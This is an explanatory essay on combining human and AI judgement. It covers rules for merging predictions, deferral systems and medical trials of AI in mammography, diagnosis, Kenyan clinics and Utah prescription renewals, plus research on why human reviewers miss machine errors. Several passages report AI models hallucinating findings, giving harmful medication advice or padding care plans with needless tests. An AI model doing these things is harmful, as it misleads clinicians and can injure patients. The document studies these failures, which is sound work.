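The covariance on the right measures how well the person's weight follows their advantage over the machine. It is 0.175 in the table, more than the 0.125 on the left, but only 0.10 in the version with more even errors. However, whenever a pair beats both of its members in this model, at least one type of case does no better than it would with the person alone. Type 2 patients would have been better off with the doctor alone, which could be unfair if they mostly belonged to one ethnic group.

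If we assume that the pair's error lies between the person's and the machine's, we rule out some real gains. If the doctor grades a patient one step too high and the program one step too low, their average is right. In Steyvers and colleagues' model, errors can cancel like this, so a pair can gain even when both are equally good on every type of case.

The most general limit concerns fixed rules for settling disagreements. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered yes-or-no questions and parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A rule C turns their probabilities p₁, …, pₙ into one answer. Call it reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases. The theorem shows that every reliable rule follows the same party k all the time:

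C(p₁, …, pₙ) = p_k rounded to 0 or 1, whenever every probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

Averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party will sometimes do worse than each party would alone. A rule may break ties at exactly 50% either way.

Combining a doctor's predictions with a program's can give worse results than using either alone, even when both are calibrated and equally accurate. Suppose 55 of 100 patients are ill. A doctor gives 50 patients a 90% chance of illness, and 45 of them are ill. The doctor gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them are ill. The doctor therefore classifies 85 patients correctly. A program that gives the same two probabilities does as well, but disagrees with the doctor about ten patients, all of them healthy. Using the more confident prediction means calling all ten ill, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. Averaging also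 means calling them ill, because the average is 55%. Either rule classifies only 80 patients correctly.

A hospital with records of both sets of predictions would know that a patient was healthy whenever the two disagreed, and could get 90 right. The theorem shows that such gains require evidence about how the parties' errors are related, or a reason to think the errors are independent. The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. That exception supports letting the machine normally decide and having a person override only obvious mistakes, such as a prediction that a man in a hip cast will go to the cinema.

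### Rules that learn when to defer

A "learning to defer" system decides which cases to hand to a person. It uses past cases with known outcomes, along with the person's answers, to estimate how often the person and the machine are right about each kind of case. It then sends each new case to whichever is more likely to be right, after allowing for the time the person would need. This can work better than the simpler rule of handing over every case where the machine's prediction is uncertain, because people may find those cases even harder. For example, if a program reads 65% of blurry scans correctly and radiologists read 60% correctly, those scans should stay with the program.

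*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) traces the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, which built the person's decisions into the machine's training. Later systems choose among several experts. Collecting enough answers from each expert is expensive, and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* offers a method that needs no extra training when the experts change. Experts' recorded answers can also go out of date as they learn, tire or change jobs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

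The person in such a system usually doesn't see the machine's prediction. This prevents double-counting, but it also discards any information the prediction adds about the case. Alternatively, the person can judge first, without seeing the prediction, and a formula can then combine the two. This is Meehl's mechanical method, with the person's impression as one of the inputs. Steyvers and colleagues found that such a formula became more accurate when people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, for the combination to be more accurate than either the person or the machine alone, each one's confidence must match its accuracy and the two must make different errors.

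### Showing facts instead of a prediction

In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) propose that the machine pick out a few important facts about each case and leave the prediction to the person. A hiring manager, for instance, would see the few details in a long application that matter most for that candidate, and could check them and combine them with impressions from the interview. The manager may also find it easier to avoid double-counting a fact than a percentage, because they can see whether they already knew the fact.

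How well this works depends on how people interpret the selection. Suppose a program mentions a driver's record only when it is bad. When the record isn't mentioned, a sophisticated reader concludes that it is clean, while a naive reader assumes that it is average. Guo and Spiess show that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can badly mislead naive ones, and that the best such selection can be too hard to compute. They recommend designing for naive readers.

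A test of the idea used simulated readers and data about roughly 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the readers' losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 available facts. More facts can make a naive reader's estimate worse, for example when a cheap house has a feature that usually goes with expensive ones.

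No real people took part in this test. The model also assumes that the algorithm has all the information about the case, including what the reader has to work out, so it can select facts that lead to the right answer. A diagnostic program isn't given the correct diagnosis, so the facts it selects could mislead a doctor in the same cases where its prediction would have been wrong.

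## Dividing medical cases between doctors and AI

Doctors and AI can share medical work in three ways. The AI can advise a doctor who makes the decision, it can handle a case alone, or cases can be sorted so that some go to a doctor and others to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which X-rays a hospital should send to a radiologist and which to an AI, and Swedish breast-cancer clinics have tried similar sorting with real patients. The evidence is strongest for sorting, because a large randomised trial followed these patients for two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

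### Sorting mammograms

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on the image.

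| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. They tend to be aggressive, so a good screening programme has few of them. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a rate 12% lower with AI. With so few cases the difference could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set the largest acceptable increase at 20%, and the whole interval lies below that limit, so the trial shows that screening with AI is "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than the agreed margin.

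Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Specificity is the share of women without breast cancer whom the radiologists did not call back for more tests. It was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists called back about 15 in every 1,000 of these women.

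Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next mammogram. Finding them early may save lives, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But a few might never have caused harm, and treating those was unnecessary. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell how many of the extra cancers were harmless and how many were worth finding early.

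The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. It would have fallen by half if one radiologist had read each mammogram instead of two, so most women in the AI group had only one reader. Countries where one radiologist already reads each mammogram could not reduce work by dropping a second reading.

AI may have helped in MASAI, when its predictions gave Agarwal's radiologists no gain on average, because its score directed the second readings to the women most likely to have cancer. This didn't depend on radiologists combining the score correctly with their own view. A radiologist may also share fewer mistakes with the AI than with a second radiologist, as in Steyvers and colleagues' much simpler task. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the AI's marks on the images, because the AI group had both. It also doesn't show what happens after ten years of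 reading with those marks, when radiologists may have lost some of their unaided skill, as some research on endoscopists suggests.

### Advice on written cases

A chatbot can advise a doctor on almost any case, but in early trials doctors gained little from the advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use the usual reference websites, and half could also use GPT-4, a large language model (an AI that reads and writes text). Each case summarised a real patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

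Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Oddly, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who were using it. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined their instructions to the model beforehand and gave it the whole case, while 29 of the 50 doctors had never used such a tool or used it less than once a month. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

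GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores matter less than whether the same pattern appears elsewhere. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects results from other trials, including two more that scored doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, 5 cases | 36% | 43% | 44% |
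| Listing possible diagnoses, 302 cases | 44% | 52% | 59% |

The second row comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a later trial by Goh's team in which 92 doctors had to say what to do for a patient. In this trial GPT-4 did improve doctors' scores, by an adjusted 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), and those who used it spent about two minutes longer on each case. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) note that doctors could have spent the extra time on useful thought or just on checking the AI's answer. They also warn against concluding that AI suits treatment decisions better than diagnosis, since the two trials differed in their cases and scoring.

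The third row is from an experiment by McDuff and colleagues with 20 doctors and a medical version of Google's PaLM 2. In this row, a case counts as solved if the right diagnosis was among ten suggestions.

The last two rows show augmentation, but none of the three shows synergy. On treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone, so they neither made its answers worse overall nor improved them in any way the marking scheme measured.

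### Advice on complex heart patients

Specialist doctors may gain more from an AI adapted to the task. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google, on the records of 107 patients who had come to a Stanford clinic with suspected inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists took part, and for each patient, one wrote an assessment with AMIE's help and another wrote one without it.

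Three specialists in these diseases then judged the assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments written with AMIE and 24.3% of those written without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. The specialists preferred the AMIE version for 46.7% of patients and the unaided version for 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

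AMIE also introduced mistakes. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a probable hallucination (a statement with no basis in the record) that mattered clinically. Once AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was in no scan report, then withdrew it when the cardiologist questioned it. In another case, two tests disagreed about how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE's answer was that one of them must be wrong. The cardiologist found in the chart that the patient had been treated between the two tests. AMIE had no access to the test dates, so the cardiologist supplied the kind of contextual information that Meehl's broken leg example illustrates.

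Because the trial used old records, the assessments did not affect anyone's treatment. The trial also compared cardiologists only with other cardiologists, so it could detect augmentation but not synergy.

### Advice in Kenyan clinics

The best trial evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

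In 2024, Penda's record system had a button that sent the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for comment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, asked experienced doctors to review 1,469 consultations in which officers had used the button. The doctors judged that the AI had given harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), most often by recommending the wrong medicine. In 67 of the 115, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the officer's final notes. The AI's advice also dealt with a risk in the officer's original notes in 118 consultations.

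By a simple count, the advice did more good than harm, and follow-up found no patient injured by the bad advice. But the officers were poor at rejecting harmful advice. They adopted 58% of it at least in part, even though they changed nothing in 62% of all consultations. A review like this relies on doctors' opinions about which advice was harmful, a problem some researchers avoid by planting known errors in the AI's output.

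In 2025 the same group ran a trial with a version that checked the notes automatically and raised a red alert when something looked wrong. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. They assigned officers rather than patients because officers could apply what they learned from the AI with one patient to later patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

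Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77).

The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the two groups attended different clinics. Suppose clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and AI reduces failures in both:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
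|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 24 of 800 (3%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |
| Without AI | 8 of 200 (4%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The AI looks harmful in the last column only because most of its patients went to clinic A. In the Kenyan trial, one clinic provided 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group, while another provided 2% and 13% respectively. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The estimate favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, so an uneven mix of patients is the most likely explanation for the raw result.

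Even so, the trial didn't show that the AI helped. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The estimated effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, though its results make a large one unlikely.

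The officers' notes clearly improved. When experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, the odds that they rated the diagnosis as appropriate were 1.7 times as high with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan rose by about as much. This might not have made a measurable difference to patients for at least two reasons. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without AI, which left little room for improvement, and officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 20% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

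That looks like automation neglect, whereas in the 2024 review officers adopted most of the harmful advice. The two studies used different versions of the AI, but together they suggest that these officers needed to get better at telling good advice from bad, and that trusting the AI more or less in every case wouldn't have helped them much.

### AI diagnosing alone

If doctors use AI's advice poorly, the AI could make the diagnosis instead. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 22, 2026) announced a study in the journal *Science* that tested MAI-DxO, a system in which AI models act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. It scored 80% on more typical emergency cases, and the doctors scored 47%.

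The test is more realistic than a written summary that gives all the facts. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier account of the system, the doctor or AI starts with a few facts, then chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, each at a realistic price. A separate AI, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and answers the questions. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.

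But nobody in the simulation meets a patient. A doctor in a clinic can press on a sore abdomen or see that a man who says he is fine can't climb onto the examination couch. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves, and a made-up test result may be tidier than a real one. The journal's cases all have a diagnosis that was worth publishing, while many people in an ordinary waiting room have nothing seriously wrong. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, they weren't specialists working together, as doctors might on a hard case in a hospital.

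Other studies fill some of these gaps. Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients and describe their symptoms by text message. A Google system listed the right diagnosis first in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for 20 primary-care doctors, though the doctors weren't used to working by text. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) used the records of 76 real emergency patients. Given only the information available when each patient was first assessed, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

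AI is now better than generalist doctors at diagnosing from written facts. The remaining doubt is mostly about how well it can collect those facts from a sick person. None of the tests comparing AI with doctors shows whether patients recover faster. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft plans a hospital study.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

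Utah is the first American state to let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). The programme began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. It covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a doctor or other licensed professional has already prescribed it. State and federal laws don't normally allow this. Utah waived its own rules, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

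Doctors check the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the AI is supposed to pass difficult cases to a doctor automatically. The only published results come from this first phase, so they show how often doctors agreed with the AI, but not how patients fare without a doctor's check. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

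Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The difference matters once the checks stop, because at 91% agreement the AI would renew about six or seven prescriptions per 100 requests that a doctor would have questioned. Some of those renewals might be safe, since a doctor's disagreement doesn't prove the AI wrong. However, the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

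Utah's medical licensing board wants the programme stopped, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of objection in April 2026. Part of the dispute is about how much information the AI has about a patient. A pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot, according to an objection quoted in Drug Topics (2026). In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing health record before renewing a prescription. It compares the benefits of the record with the information American doctors usually have when they renew one.

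The AI's prescription renewals should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get. A doctor who renews a prescription between appointments may not take the patient's blood pressure either, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. To find out whether the AI does better or worse, the state would need to follow patients in both systems and count the harms, including those from missed doses.

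*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, had pilots in Utah, and two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### What doctors still add

Many doctors would say they are better than AI at choosing a treatment. Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia, makes this case in *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026). He argues that diagnosis is largely pattern recognition, which AI does well, but treatment means setting priorities, often under uncertainty.

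Barone and colleagues give the example of a frail patient with kidney disease who learns that they have cancer of the gut. An AI can estimate the risk of complications from an operation, but a high risk doesn't mean that avoiding surgery is better, because the cancer might be worse than the complications. The choice also depends on how the patient weighs a longer life against a hard recovery.

On tests with a marking scheme, though, doctors don't do better than AI on treatment either. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports a study in which 21 primary-care doctors and a Google system each saw actors playing patients. Specialists judged the first-visit treatment plan appropriate for 72% of the doctors' cases and 95% of the AI's, though the doctors again had to use an unfamiliar text chat. On written cases, o1 scored 89% and doctors 34%. Parsons's argument is stronger for decisions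 that no marking scheme covers well, such as the choice about surgery. Even there, an AI can ask patients what they want, so doctors may have an advantage only while they know the patient better.

Doctors do seem to be better at leaving things out of care plans. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a study in NEJM AI that gave 20 language models the notes from 200 clinic and emergency visits and asked each model for care plans. At 2026 Medicare prices, the AI plans cost an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the plans of the doctors who wrote the notes. The average for individual models ranged from $209 to $599.

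Much of the difference came from tests. The doctors had ordered none at about two-thirds of the visits, and the models added some at 45% to 79% of those. Many of the added tests were routine blood tests, which can add expense and produce abnormal results in healthy people. A common panel measures 14 substances, and the normal range for each typically includes 95% of healthy people. If the results were independent, about half of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result, and some would have unnecessary follow-up tests.

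Some of the extra care was useful. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something that the doctor had left out. The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the doctors had seen the patients and the models had only the notes. A doctor who saw that a patient looked well may not have written down every reason for not ordering a blood test.

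The researchers concluded that, for now, a clinician who has seen the patient should decide what to order. In principle, that clinician could keep only the useful additions, but the study didn't test whether clinicians can tell which ones are useful, and the Kenyan officers often couldn't. Telling the models to save money reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it. Better design may reduce it further. In its 2025 evaluation, MAI-DxO had to consider the price of each test, and it diagnosed cases more accurately than ordinary language models while spending less.

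## Making a human check catch the machine's errors

A hospital that has a radiologist review a program's scans expects the second check to catch what the first one missed. How well this works depends on whether the two fail on the same cases. Suppose a program misses 10 of every 100 tumours and a radiologist working alone misses 20. If their misses are independent, the radiologist overlooks a fifth of the program's missed tumours, just like any others, and only 2 in 100 get past both. Multiplying the miss rates (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) gives the right answer only when the misses are independent. In general, if a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

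a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

About 5.6 tumours in 100 get past both the radiologist and the program if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, nearly three times as many as if their misses were independent. Their misses can be correlated even if neither influences the other, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect.

Reviewers usually see the machine's answer before they have formed their own, which makes their errors more dependent on the machine's. The checker in the first section corrected 80% of a machine's errors and spoiled 2% of its correct outputs, which cut the error rate from 5% to 2.9%. Suppose the machine's answer shapes what the checker looks for, and the catch rate falls to 40%. In 10,000 cases, the checker then repairs 200 of the 500 errors but still spoils 190 correct outputs. That leaves 490 errors, or 4.9%, only ten fewer than with no review. At these rates,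 if a new version of the machine errs in fewer than about 4.8% of cases, the reviews will add more errors than they remove.

### Why checkers miss errors

Attention fades during long periods of watching. Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators were missing submarines. People watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour.

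People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. This is a problem for human checks because a better machine makes fewer errors, which makes the remaining ones harder for a person to catch.

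Some organisations try to help the checker with software that flags suspicious outputs, but if errors are rare, most of the flags will be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the software flags 9 of them along with 5% of the correct ones. The checker gets about 509 flags, of which 9 mark actual errors. A busy checker may learn to dismiss every flag without looking, because that would be right 98% of the time.

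A fourth cause is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one sees. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of people reading mammograms. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time, so to some extent they sided with the AI without collecting the evidence.

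Finally, the reviewer and the company that sells the software may each rely on the other to catch errors. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure. One fault can disable several guards at once, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Similarly, a reviewer may assume that the software has caught anything serious, while the company accepts a higher error rate because a person will review the output.

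### Students flying with an unreliable aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment on this problem, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the results in more detail. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced each event and told them what to do.

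Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

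The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain their errors. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both announcing events and giving instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more of both kinds of error, which fits Sagan's point about leaving the work to others.

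The aid still raised the students' overall score from 84 to 89 events out of 100, because they handled ordinary events better with it. But the aid alone was right on 88. The students corrected between five and six of its 12 errors and got wrong about five of the 88 events it had right, so their monitoring gained less than one event in 100 compared with simply following the aid.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "pilot" worked the controls and a "co-pilot" helped to monitor while doing arithmetic problems. The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two observers each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the six.

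The result may exaggerate the problem, because the co-pilots had other work to do and the participants were students rather than airline crews. But it fits older research that Skitka cites, in which people in groups of three who watched a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone.

The crew experiment also tested some simple remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. Students who know that instructions can be wrong can check each one as it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event.

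### Radiologists and doctors given wrong advice

Professionals also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

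| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, covers the 40 later mammograms. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists reached that score, and they barely exceeded it.

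The experiment had no group reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a good screening program, and the first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats simulated reading experiments like this one as grounds for a hypothesis, not as proof. They are weaker evidence for how often AI would mislead a clinic's radiologists than for the claim that experience only partly protects against its errors.

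Training people to use AI also gives only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

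Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages include three of the six cases on which both groups had good advice. If the doctors did equally well on those, the gaps on the other three were about twice as large. Doctors did not have to use the AI, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

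Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information misleads doctors, whatever its source. This is a fair objection, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice. It can't show that doctors trust a machine more than they would trust a colleague or a textbook that made the same mistake. To test that, the trial would have to give some of the doctors the same errors from a person. But a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors has a problem in either case. It needs to know how many errors they catch, and the psychological reason they miss the others matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

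### Doctors who could see the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice that a machine is wrong when they see what happens to patients. The 223 participants, who said they were practising doctors, each saw 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

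In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The 105 doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

The doctors' choices helped hide the error. Because they gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. Anyone who looked only at recoveries would have thought the labels were right. To find the error, a doctor had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients and, separately, among untreated patients. But the typical doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

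In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. This time the 118 doctors saw plenty of untreated patients recover, but they still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the correct answer was zero.

The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it can be sensible to defer to a classification that someone has presumably tested. A real doctor would also have the patient's history and other treatments to consider. But the experiment still qualifies Berger and colleagues' hopeful results on feedback, because it shows that people can see the outcome of every decision they make and still fail to learn that a machine is wrong if its advice determines which outcomes they see.

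### Admissions officers who made up their own minds

Experts don't always follow the machine. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate and differed only in which past years' data they were trained on, yet they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, the admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

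If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants randomly given the higher score would have got in more often. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the higher score might have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter.

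The officers had good reasons to form their own view. They read essays and recommendation letters, the university used the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score decided a case. Their task was very different from reading a mammogram with a suggested rating beside it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the officers made good decisions. People who ignore a score are unaffected by its arbitrary part, but they also lose any useful information it contains.

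Lee and colleagues describe a study of a child-welfare hotline that offers better evidence that people can catch a machine's errors at work. Staff were less likely to follow the risk score when the computer displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the family from the call, so their judgement didn't depend on the score.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

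The most direct way to keep a reviewer's errors independent of the machine's is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had volunteers judge imaginary criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced the volunteers' accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

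Another option is to show the evidence without ever giving a recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the public whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants saw an AI's yes-or-no answer, which was right 70% of the time. Others could only explore the evidence for and against. Those who saw the answer needed less evidence before saying yes than people who had no AI. Benk and Miller detected no such difference in those who could only explore the evidence.

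Accuracy was about the same in every group, though, so the benefit was a different mix of errors rather than fewer of them. That difference could matter a great deal in forensic analysis, where an error can wrongly identify someone as a suspect, but less in a task where both kinds of error do equal harm.

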